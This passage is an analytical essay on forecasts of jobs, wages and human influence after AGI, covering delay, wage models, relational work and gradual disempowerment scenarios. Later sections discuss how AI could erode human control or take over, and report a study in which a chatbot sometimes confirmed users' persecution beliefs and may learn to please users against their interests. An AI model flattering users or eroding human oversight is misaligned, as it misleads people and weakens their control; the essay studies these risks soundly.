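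Comparing rich people with poor people can mislead, because they differ in much more than money. Some of what the rich buy also appeals to them because others can't afford it, and that appeal might disappear if everyone became rich. Records of what lottery winners buy would be a better test of whether people who get more money spend it on human tutors, carers and musicians even when a good machine costs much less.

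## Forecasts of human jobs and pay

Some forecasters argue that people will keep their jobs after AGI because people and organizations take decades to change, so jobs will outlast the need for them. Others expect lasting demand, meaning that buyers will still want human work after these delays have ended. In the formula for the human share, the argument from delay is about the half-life H and the argument from lasting demand is about the lasting share L, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

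### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument for delay. They call AI a "normal technology," but don't mean that it is mundane or predictable (*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, 2025). They expect AI to matter as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but to take decades.

In their account, a technology changes the economy in four stages. Researchers invent something, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and then firms, professions and laws adapt. Better AI models speed up the early stages but not the last one, which depends on how fast people and organizations can change. Electricity is the usual example. American factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rearranged whole production lines around them, some 40 years after the first power stations opened.

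In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) restated the argument for AI researchers in July. Narayanan argues that no milestone in a company's lab, even an AI that builds its own successor, would suddenly put everyone out of work, because the obstacles lie outside the lab. AI is unreliable, has to fit into existing computer systems, and lacks the unwritten knowledge of doctors and lawyers, and regulations often forbid its use. Narayanan thinks AI could transform the economy even if the models stopped improving, but expects clearing these obstacles to take a couple of decades.

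Narayanan's team has tried to measure reliability separately from ability. An AI agent that scores 70 percent on a test might do the same 70 percent of the tasks correctly every time, so a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten, so somebody has to check everything. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

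Software engineering shows why faster work need not mean fewer workers. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. The rest is deciding what to build, and then testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and answering for it. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If coding takes one third of engineers' time (s) and becomes 10 times faster (k), each engineer's output rises by a factor of 1.43. A company would still need 70 percent of its engineers to produce the same software, or 67 percent if coding were instant. Customers may also order more software if it becomes cheaper, which would be a rebound.

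The calculation assumes that AI doesn't affect the other two thirds of the job. AGI, as defined here, could also decide what to build and handle delivery. Narayanan answers partly that people shouldn't let it. He says a future in which AI owns and runs companies would be "already dystopian," even if the AI behaved well. That may be a good reason to keep people in charge, but it is an argument about what voters and governments should do, and slow adoption would not settle it.

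The historical cases support the assumption of delay fairly well. Tractors took 40 years to replace most farm horses, and AT&T took almost 60 to replace its local operators. But delays can end abruptly, as they did for remote work in 2020. New companies have no old routines to change, and AI could help businesses adopt it. If the delay turned out to be five years instead of 25, the same number of jobs would be left at the end, but Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about the date, and people would have much less time to retrain or change the law.

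### Fast adoption, few lost jobs

About 40 percent of American workers used AI on the job in 2025, roughly twice the share in 2023. In one national survey, the share rose from 40.7 percent in November 2025 to 45.2 percent in May 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). Other surveys give lower figures, partly because they ask different questions. One source reports that 28 percent of employees use AI at least weekly (Chalfant, 2026, *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*). Heavy use is growing fastest. The share of adults who use AI at least six days a week, for any purpose, rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August (Edelman, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*).

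AI still takes up little of the working week. In the survey that Nordqvist describes, workers used AI for 6.3 percent of all working hours in May and saved time equal to 2.2 percent of those hours. If users and nonusers work similar hours, the average user spends about 14 percent of working hours with AI and saves about two hours a week. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in how much they collaborate. So people have adopted AI much faster than they have reorganized their work around it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

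AI's effect on total employment is hard to find. Smith (2026) points out in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* that the employment rate of Americans of prime working age is near its record high, and that software developers make up a growing share of the workforce. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI has hardly changed since ChatGPT's release. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked Danish surveys on chatbot use to official employment records. Most employers in the exposed occupations had introduced chatbots, but the effects on earnings and hours were close to zero. Yet *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average American worker sees a 20 percent chance of losing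 their job to AI within two years.

New graduates may be an exception. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a Stanford policy brief, suggests that AI may be partly responsible for their difficulty in finding work, while Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. The history of telephone operators is a reason to take possible harm to new graduates seriously. If AI were starting to end an occupation, as dialing ended theirs, hiring of young people would probably fall long before total employment did.

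Stable employment is also weak evidence for delay, because it has other possible explanations. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, since AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. Radiologists are now in short supply, although American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*. Radiologists weren't slow to use AI, but it could do only part of their work. Besides reading scans, they check the patient's history, judge urgency and sign the report. Demand for scans also grew as the population aged. AGI could do the remaining tasks, so radiologists' first ten years with AI are a poor guide to what would happen after AGI.

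### Forecasts that expected too little

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

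| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | Solution published in September 2026 |
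| Work tasks done with help from AI | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None yet (most forecasters) | None yet |

Forecasters did better in some other exercises. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. On a test of simple computer use, the median forecast was 60 percent and the result was 72.6 percent. Todd, who was more bullish than most, probably overestimated this year's revenue. So forecasters can sometimes predict AI progress a year ahead, but many did not expect the fast progress of 2025 to continue.

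The table partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If advances in the lab quickly led to job losses, forecasters who underestimated the advances should also have underestimated the losses, but they didn't. However, use and revenue, which depend on customers, also grew faster than expected. Adoption seems to be ahead of forecasts, while the slow last stage, in which firms reorganize, has barely begun. Eighteen months of data cannot show whether that stage will take five years or thirty.

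Narayanan's view of what AI can do has held up less well. In July he thought AI was nowhere near the "Eureka moments" of great scientists, but two months later OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem. His forecast doesn't depend heavily on that view, because he expects the obstacles outside the lab to last whatever AI can do. But the solution makes it riskier to count on AI's weaknesses to protect jobs.

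### Restrepo's model of wages

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, asks what happens to wages in the long run. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AGI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is then

X = L + Q/α

where L is the work people do, Q is the computing power devoted to that work, and α is the computing power it takes to replace one unit of human work. A high α means that people are hard to replace. Restrepo treats the human touch this way. An AI therapist may need vast computing power to make up for not being human, but there is some amount that would be enough.

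Restrepo then separates bottleneck work from supplementary, or accessory, work. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, because otherwise its price would rise without limit. Growing food, producing energy and doing science are likely examples. Supplementary work can stay the same size while the economy grows, without becoming extremely expensive. His suggested examples are crafts, hospitality, court work and perhaps academic economics.

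AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, meaning work that growth depends on, though people may do some of it too. Suppose only humans drilled wells for energy. The number of drillers is limited, so as the rest of the economy grew, a shortage of drilling would hold it back, and the price of drilling would rise until it was worth using computing power to do it. The price of supplementary work, which the economy can grow without, doesn't have to rise in this way, so people may keep doing some of it permanently because the computing power has better uses.

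If all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

Y = A · (Q + H)

where A is what one unit of computing power produces, Q is now all the computing power in the economy, and H is the computing power it would take to replace every worker. People and computers simply add up. Someone whom it would take c units to replace earns A · c, because that is what the freed computing power can produce elsewhere. If a unit produces $2 an hour, a nurse who would take 15 units to replace earns $30 an hour, and a clerk who would take 2 units earns $4. People who do supplementary work that AI leaves alone earn less than it would cost to automate them, or else someone would automate them.

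Better software doesn't necessarily lower these wages. If it halved the computing power needed for every job, each unit of computing power would also produce twice as much, so A · c would stay the same. Workers' wages fall when the computing power AI needs to do their job drops faster than the computing power it needs for other jobs.

The labor share, which is the fraction of national income paid to workers, becomes

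H / (Q + H)

and it tends to zero as computing power grows. Restrepo's figures suggest how far away that could be. He puts the world's computing power at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. At the lower figure, four billion workers would be equivalent to 4 × 10²⁵, or 40,000 times the computing power of all the world's machines. Computing power would have to grow 40,000-fold before the labor share fell to half, and about four million-fold before it fell to 1 percent. AGI might need far less computing power than a brain, however, in which case the share would fall much sooner.

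In Restrepo's model, workers as a group end up earning more than before AGI. Restrepo argues that a group of them could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so employers in a competitive market must pay them at least that much. But the model's pre-AGI economy has no machines or land, so workers need only one another. Real workers would need farmland and energy, and Restrepo acknowledges that they would have to outbid the AI economy for them. The result also applies only to total wages, so a clerk can be worse off even if a nurse gains more than the clerk loses.

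How quickly this affects people depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, people move gradually from automated tasks to the ones that remain. If software is the limit, wages can drop suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last task in a job, much as a town's telephone operators lost their work the day the exchange switched to dial.

The model leaves out behavioral inertia and gives lasting preferences only a limited role, since it assumes that enough computing power can always outweigh them. That assumption holds for telephone operators, whom callers now manage without, but not for chess, because no amount of computing power would turn an engine into the human opponent that players want. This alone wouldn't keep the labor share from falling toward zero, since the economy can grow without more paid chess players. But if people kept spending a steady part of their growing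 income on work that only humans could supply, the labor share would stop falling before it reached zero.

### Imas's case for the relational sector

That is roughly what Imas expects. Suppose a household spends $80 of every $100 on ordinary goods and $20 on relational services such as teaching and care. If AI cuts the price of the goods by three quarters, the same goods cost $20, which leaves $60 to spare. If the household splits that $60 evenly between goods and services, it spends $50 on each. It gets two and a half times as many goods as before, but goods fall from 80 percent of its spending to 50 percent.

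Farming's share of American workers similarly fell from about 40 percent in 1900 to less than 2 percent today. People eat more now, but they spent most of their extra income on other things. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75 percent of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. He also notes that the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio is much higher for things like dining out, entertainment and education. Care, teaching, hospitality and similar work already employ nearly 50 million Americans.

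Prices would reinforce the shift. A barber cannot cut hair ten times as fast, so haircuts become expensive compared with factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. People usually complain that it makes schools and hospitals expensive, but Imas sees it as an advantage because the money goes to workers.

Imas accepts that the labor share may fall, so he and Restrepo could both be right about the first decades after AGI. They disagree about how far it will fall. The table uses invented numbers to compare two outcomes for an economy where wages now make up $60 of every $100 of output. In the first, total wages stop growing at $80. In the second, they settle at 12 percent of output, as they would if people spent a fifth of their income on the relational sector and three fifths of that went to workers.

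| Output | Wages if computing costs cap them | Wages if relational spending keeps pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | $60 (60%) | $60 (60%) |
| $1,000 | $80 (8%) | $120 (12%) |
| $10,000 | $80 (0.8%) | $1,200 (12%) |

When output has grown tenfold, the labor share has collapsed in both columns, so it might be hard to tell which economist was right. When output has grown a hundredfold, wages are 15 times as high in one column as in the other. People can still work in Restrepo's economy, but living standards would hardly fall if they stopped. Customers in Imas's economy would notice at once, because they are paying for a person to do the work.

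In a comment on Imas's essay, the economist Philip Trammell objects that technology also creates new things to buy. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people are now hundreds of times richer, yet performers still receive almost none of our spending because the money went to new machine-made goods. In the household example, the spare $60 might go to products not yet invented, leaving services at $20. In reply to a related point about the decline of craftsmen, Imas says that when factories undercut craftsmen, most households were still too poor to pay for the human element. He argues that spending will turn back to human work once basic goods are cheap enough.

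The history of domestic service fits Trammell's view better. After 1910, the number of servants fell relative to the number of households, as people found better jobs and machines took over some of the work. Someone comparing rich and poor households in 1910 might have predicted that economic growth would create far more servants, because rich families kept them. After AGI there might be few better jobs to leave for, so servants, tutors and carers could be easier to hire than they were in 1920, but they would probably also earn less.

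Rich families pay for teachers and nurses partly because no machine has been able to teach or nurse, so the spending figures also don't show how much of the price is for the human rather than for the education or care. The experiments with art prints and computer games tried to isolate that part, and buyers seemed to care who made a print but not who made a game. If buyers treat most services like games, the relational sector will shrink to a few luxuries and the labor share will head toward zero, as in Restrepo's model.

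Imas's argument also requires that the people who get richer be willing to spend the money on hiring workers. If AI companies' shareholders receive most of the gains, wages depend on what those shareholders want to buy. Imas thinks the argument works best for rich countries, since many poor countries earn their income by producing the goods that AI would make cheap.

### Limits to automation

The economist Daniel Susskind adds a "general equilibrium limit" to his preference and moral limits. Machines may be better than people at everything, but they can't do everything at once. If a machine can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs, it would be wasteful to use it for gardening worth $20 an hour, so it makes sense to leave the gardening to a person. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which also explains why a country can gain from importing goods it could make more efficiently itself.

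Comparative advantage implies that people will have something to do, but Susskind stresses that it doesn't guarantee them a decent wage. Once there are enough machines to design all the drugs worth designing, additional machines can be used for gardening, and a human gardener can then charge no more than the machine costs. Restrepo makes the same point about trade. When two countries trade two goods, a large enough country produces both and sets the price of each. Something similar happened to farm horses. In 1950 there was still useful work for them, but for most horses that work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

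The idea that a preference for human work will limit automation assumes that this preference will last even when machines do the work better. Susskind doubts that many people would insist on a human doctor no matter how much better AI became, and he thinks some might come to prefer work by AI. Mechanical watches and chess show that a preference for the older practice can survive, though neither supports many jobs.

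Moral limits on automation depend on why people object to it. Someone who wants a human judge because humans explain their decisions better may change their mind once AI explains decisions better, but someone who thinks only a human has the right to sentence another human will not. Judging by the Harvard survey, these limits could protect some jobs, but clergy, judges and childcare workers would lose their special protection if enough voters came to care mainly about results.

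### Cowen's busy transition

The economist Tyler Cowen predicts no mass unemployment. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk he gave at Google DeepMind in July, Cowen (2026) argues that people will have to rebuild nearly every institution, from think tanks to governments, and expects them to be too busy to worry about having nothing to do. He doubts the rebuilding will take as long as the 40 years America needed to make good use of electricity, but thinks people who expect it within a year or two are badly wrong.

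Cowen thinks many people will gather data for AI, since most of what happens in the world is not yet in any dataset. He expects others to run experiments or take part in them, because regulators will still want drugs tested on people even when they trust a simulation. He also expects Americans and Britons to travel the world helping other countries adopt AI. Cowen says Peruvians will want a human to come and listen to their concerns, even if AI could do this better. He thinks people will also insist on debating for themselves who should hold power.

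AI has so far made Cowen work more. Someone who learns to use it early gets ahead, so an hour of effort now is unusually valuable. He thinks people will eventually have more leisure, but much of it in longer retirements rather than the short work week Keynes predicted. He also expects that, over 20 to 25 years, people obsessed with AI will take the place of about two thirds of the successful professionals who went to good schools and followed the rules, though he thinks those professionals will still earn a comfortable living.

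Cowen's forecast combines delay, rebound and some lasting demand for human contact. The history of housework supports the rebound, since households first used their machines to raise their standards. But people had to run those machines, whereas AGI could both create the need to rebuild an institution and do the rebuilding. Rebuilding also eventually ends, or at least slows down. If robots could collect the data and regulators accepted simulations, two of Cowen's main sources of jobs would disappear, and the leisure he expects later would arrive early, perhaps as unemployment.

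### A role, a wage and a living

People can have a role without being able to make a living from it. Millions of chess players have a role, because their opponents want to play a human, but hardly any earn money from it. The clerk in the example of Restrepo's model earns $4 an hour, which few people could live on at today's prices. The table applies this distinction to each forecast.

| Forecast | Will people have a role? | Will it pay? | Could they live on the pay? |
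| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Yes, directing and checking AI | Yes, at least during the delay | Probably, much as now |
| Restrepo | Yes, but the economy could do without them | Yes, up to the cost of replacing them | On average, if land and energy stay affordable |
| Imas | Yes, because customers want a human | Yes, and pay can rise with customers' incomes | Those whom customers choose could, at least in rich countries |
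| Susskind | Yes, within the three limits | Yes, but perhaps very little | Uncertain |
| Cowen | Yes, more than they can comfortably handle | Yes, for many years | Yes, though many professionals earn less |

A low wage would buy more if AGI made most things, such as food, clothes and medical advice, much cheaper. Rent might not fall as much, because it depends on land, which AGI cannot manufacture. Someone who works 40 hours a week at $4 an hour earns $160. If necessities cost $300 a week, that person needs another $140 from a source such as shares, relatives or the state.

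The same worker could live well with a large enough income from elsewhere, even if the labor share were close to zero. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and distributing the revenue. Either would require the public to keep enough power over governments and the owners of AI to collect the money. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit criticizes economists for taking conditions like this for granted.

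## Forecasts of human preferences and human control

People who lived on a public income after AGI would depend on their government to keep paying it. Governments now have a practical reason to look after their citizens, because they need taxpayers, soldiers and staff. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that much of society serves people because it needs them, and that AI could remove that need. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society as AI replaces people step by step, without a sudden takeover. It could happen even if no AI sought power, as long as companies, officials and consumers kept choosing whatever works best.

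In this account, people influence institutions deliberately, as when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and also simply by being needed. For example, soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd if their government treats its people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed may matter more than voting, though it is easy to overlook because no society has ever done without human work. If AI did the work, people would lose this influence and much of their deliberate influence too, since a strike doesn't threaten an employer who doesn't need the strikers.

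Kulveit and colleagues claim that today's institutions give people roughly what they want but could stop doing so. They don't claim that these institutions are just. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to get necessities such as food and energy.

### Consumers, firms, states and culture

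Attachment to human roles could slow this process, but probably not equally everywhere.

Household purchases make up about 70 percent of American output, so producers have to care what people want. Consumers who value human work can keep some of it going by paying for it, but only while they have money, which most of them get from wages. Buying human work also gives them little say over anything else. Paying extra for a human barber, for example, gives a customer no added influence over what AI companies build. Consumers may also delegate choices to AI. Many people in the survey by Wheeler and colleagues wanted an AI agent to do most of a task while they kept the final say. If the agent has narrowed 200 apartments to three, the final say covers only a small part of the decision.

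Managers have a personal interest in keeping human control of the decisions they make. But Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become better and faster than people at choosing investments and suppliers, and they expect companies that insist on human oversight to fall behind. They also expect companies to stop training people for a task well before AI can do it. Hinton's premature advice to stop training radiologists is an example.

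Kulveit and colleagues examine taxes, security and law in their discussion of states. Governments that depend on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and a government that depended on taxes from AI companies might be too. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders out of sympathy with a crowd. Ministers might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Voters would surely object if elections were abolished, but they might not notice if elections came to have less influence on what governments do.

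The comparison with oil states also offers some reassurance. Norway was already an established democracy when it found oil around 1969, and it has remained one. This suggests that institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them. Norway is only a partial test, because it still taxes its citizens and needs them to work.

Culture has depended on people even more directly, because ideas and customs needed human minds to spread. A custom that ruined the people who followed it tended to disappear with them. AI could write, spread and select ideas without this limit. People's attachment to human art and company would preserve some human culture, but perhaps only as a niche. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whom make more elaborate art and reach more people than before but have little influence over the states they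 live in.

Kulveit and colleagues see a problem with relying on the healthier parts of society to correct the others. For example, they argue that if a government taxed AI companies and shared the money, people would come to depend on its payments just as it stopped needing them for tax revenue.

### How inertia could keep people in charge

People hold nearly all positions of authority today, which gives them an advantage. To replace judges or legislators with AI, someone would have to propose it, change the law and persuade the public. Status quo bias would also favor the human incumbents. Many people also think it wrong for AI to do certain jobs, including judging. If voters hold this view strongly, the law could reserve those jobs for people long after AI could do them better.

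Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides toward disaster with almost no opposition. Their feedback loops all make the problem worse, but historically people have often resisted. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička expects more resistance as AI spreads, since people often try to restore freedom they feel is threatened. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than the textile workers were.

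The machine breakers are a mixed precedent. They did not stop the machines for long, but unlike today's workers, most of them couldn't vote. Jedlička's point that countries will differ seems stronger. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and China controls it in other ways, so people might lose influence in one place and keep it in another. Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowerment as global and permanent, which requires nearly every country to fail to prevent it.

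Slow change also gives people time to see what is happening. In the LessWrong post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that much of the work on this problem can wait, because society will understand it better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help. By contrast, a coup or a sudden AI takeover might leave no time to respond.

### When rivals delegate more

Customs and laws protect people only if the organizations that follow them survive. Suppose that companies with people in charge do 90 percent of an industry's business, and that rivals which leave decisions to AI grow faster by d a year. A simple growth model, which isn't from Kulveit and colleagues, then gives

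h / (1 − h) = 9 · e^(−d·t)

where h is the share of business that companies with people in charge still do after t years. It falls to half when t = 2.2/d. If the rivals grow 2 percentage points faster, that takes about 110 years. If they grow 20 points faster, it takes 11.

The size of d therefore matters a great deal, but Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate it. It could even be negative where customers trust companies more when people run them. After AGI, the gap would probably be large in trading or warfare, where seconds count, and small in running a village school.

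A government can reduce d to zero within its borders by requiring every company to keep people in charge and enforcing the rule. Kulveit and colleagues support such rules but call them "stopgaps." The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. A country that adopted the rule alone could also fall behind others, which would worry its generals most.

Davidson thinks coordination may be easier than this suggests. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and the people who run them have strong reasons not to lose control. Honest AI advisers could warn them and help them reach agreements. But Davidson also says coordination could fail if rivals refuse inspections. To trust a rival's AI, a country would have to inspect how the rival trained it, and the rival might refuse because the inspectors could learn its secrets. Each side would want the other to allow inspections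 first.

The historical cases offer little guidance here. Farmers who kept horses too long lost money, and neighbors could buy their land. A country that kept too many human decision-makers might fear losing a war, which is a much stronger reason to give up a cherished practice.

### Kings without power

Even if people keep their positions, those positions may come to carry less power. Replying to Davidson, Kulveit gives the British monarchy as an example. The government still does many things in the king's name. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the tax office, descends from officials who collected customs for the crown in about the 13th century. Kings then had a large say in what people paid and could spend the money, while the present king has almost no say in either.

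Another commenter objects that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. Later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others. If AI followed this pattern, it would take over some countries by force and the rest would then surrender. That is closer to the sudden takeover that Kulveit and colleagues contrast with their own scenario.

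This is a good objection to using kings as evidence that power can be lost unnoticed, but it doesn't affect the narrower point that a title can survive without the power. A bill still legally needs the monarch's assent, but no British monarch has refused it since 1708. An outside observer can't tell whether a king agrees with every bill or has no choice.

A human judge could end up in a similar position. Suppose AI reads the evidence, drafts the ruling and predicts whether a higher court would overturn it. The judge has 10 minutes for each case and must explain any change in writing. The law would still require a human judge, and people who think only a human should pass sentence might be satisfied. But the judge would have neither the time nor much reason to disagree with the AI. Attachment to human roles thus protects what people can see, such as the person on the bench, better than it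 protects the work behind it.

The king's example also shows why ownership may not be enough to keep people in control. Kulveit argues that AI could earn income in people's names while they had little say in how the money was earned or spent. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites a related example from Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

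### When delegation becomes the habit

Inertia preserves human control only while that is the existing practice. Once an office has relied on AI for 10 years, inertia will keep the AI in place, much as forgetfulness and laziness kept Bing in place among the people who took $10 to make it their default. Home working also became harder to undo once people had bought the equipment and moved farther from the office.

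Jedlička calls this lock-in, which happens when routines, past spending and the need to fit in with others make a choice hard to undo. In the 19th century the United States had more than 20 incompatible railway gauges, and one became standard partly because of the outcome of the Civil War. AI systems could become standard in a similar way. People whose jobs and income depend on these systems might then form a political bloc to defend them, much as unions have defended human jobs.

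In the formula for the human share, a long half-life H helps people at first because they give up old practices slowly. But if a later generation wanted to take decisions back from AI, that change would also be slow. A slow change is safer than a fast one only if people use the time to decide what they want to keep.

People may also lose the skills they would need to go back. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes this as a chain of events. Institutions respond to whatever crisis is most visible, and human deliberation begins to look slow and expensive. The institutions delegate more to AI, so their staff get less practice. Eventually nobody has the expertise to challenge the AI, although people still vote and officials still have formal authority.

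In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as a right to contest AI decisions only delay this to between 25 and 35 years. These numbers come from the model's assumptions, not from observing institutions, so they are not a forecast of when anything will happen. Sahoo's proposed remedy is more useful. Governments would reserve some important decisions for people even where AI was faster, partly to keep people in practice.

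A critic of Sahoo accepts this chain but thinks it starts earlier, because people and institutions had already lost much of the skill they need before they began delegating to AI, and this loss makes them delegate sooner. The critic cites American literacy tests, in which the share of adults at the lowest levels rose from 19 percent in 2017 to 28 percent in 2023. School results also began to decline years before the pandemic.

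These figures show that some skills fell before most people had used an AI chatbot. They don't show that the fall makes institutions delegate, since the weakest readers rarely run ministries. Weak skills could lead to delegation, and delegation could also weaken skills further. Researchers could check by testing the skills of staff in many offices before AI arrives and again several years later. If the critic is right, the offices with the weakest staff should delegate earliest. If Sahoo is right, skills should fall most in the offices that delegate most, even among offices that started with equal skills. The answer would affect policy, because better schools could prevent the problem the critic describes but would do less to prevent people from losing skills at work.

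### Wants that AI could change

The argument so far has been about whether institutions will serve people's wants, and it has taken those wants as given. In 2026 Kulveit criticized economists for making the same assumption about life after AGI. Most economic models treat people's preferences as fairly stable and leave their origins to other fields. Some economists do study how families pass on values, but forecasts of the AGI economy rarely use their work. Assuming stable preferences is reasonable when nobody can easily change what millions of people want, but Kulveit thinks the assumption could fail once AI understands people much better than they understand it.

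Kulveit compares people after AGI to a five-year-old with her parents. The child has real preferences, but her parents can usually change them. They may use pressure or tricks, but often they only need to point out a consequence or let her try something new. If they are religious, she will probably believe in God. She also knows much less than they do, so an adult could easily exploit her. The law protects her from some kinds of influence and leaves others to her parents. He suggests that adults might need similar legal protection from AI. Governments would then have to decide which kinds of persuasion to forbid, which is hard to reconcile with the usual liberal view that adults should judge for themselves.

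If Kulveit is right, AI could change the lasting share L to some extent. The newcomer test would also become less useful, because AI would have helped to form the wants of a newcomer who had talked to it every day since childhood. Imas expects people to keep paying for human teachers and carers. That forecast would fail if AI persuaded people to stop wanting humans in these roles, and it would be too cautious if AI strengthened that preference.

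Tractors could not persuade farmers to give up horses, or telephone switches persuade callers to give up operators, but the people selling products could influence what customers wanted. AT&T taught the public to dial, and Swiss watchmakers found new ways to make mechanical watches desirable. These sellers gave everyone much the same message, whereas AI can hold a separate conversation with each customer every day and adjust to the replies.

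AI users also differ from children in important ways. A five-year-old can't leave home, but an adult can close the app, ask a rival AI or talk to friends. But children catch up with their parents, while people might never catch up with AI. Most parents also want their child to become independent, whereas a company that sells an AI companion may earn more if its customers stay dependent on it.

The best large-scale evidence on this comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used an automated system to examine 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. It looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, let the AI make moral judgments for them, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation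 in 1,000. Such problems were more frequent when people discussed relationships, lifestyle or health.

Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and seemed to send the AI's messages word for word. Some later regretted it, and one said "it wasn't me." In other conversations, the AI confirmed users' beliefs that people were persecuting them.

Even a low rate can affect many people. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by the time of the study. If each had one conversation a week, and one in 1,000 conversations carried this severe risk, more than 800,000 would carry it every week. But Claude's rate may not apply to ChatGPT, and Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could not see what users did afterward.

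Users who rated their chats gave a higher share of positive ratings than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. These conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the mix of users giving feedback may have changed over that time. Sharma and colleagues suggest that training AI on users' immediate approval may teach it to please people even when that is bad for them. They also acknowledge that people may simply like to defer to someone else.

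There is less evidence on companionship. Jedlička describes a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children became attached within days to robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. But there is no conclusive evidence that people replace human relationships with AI ones over the long term.

These findings support a modest version of the parent analogy. Some people let AI judge for them, some become attached to it, and users may reward it for behavior they later regret. The findings do not show that AI can permanently change what most people want, let alone turn a whole population against human doctors or human government. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different AI companions and measure what they want beforehand and again long after the experiment ends.

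Kulveit also warns economists about relying on many assumptions. If a forecast needs ten assumptions and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, all ten will hold only 0.6 percent of the time. This calculation is often too harsh, because it treats the assumptions as independent and supposes that a single error ruins the forecast. The same reasoning also weakens the forecast of gradual disempowerment, which assumes that AI will replace people in most roles, that competition will make delegation hard to resist, and that neither voters nor leaders will stop it.

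### Would everyone lose power?

Davidson accepts that ordinary people could lose influence this way but doubts that everyone would. If AI does all the work, the income goes to whoever owns the AI, and by default the owners are people. AI could invest their money for them, and governments could tax anything the AI systems earned for themselves. People with money would still decide which films and ideas succeeded. So a small number of owners and officials would probably hold most of the power. It is also possible that people solve alignment, the technical problem of making AI do what they want, and all lose power anyway. Davidson guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

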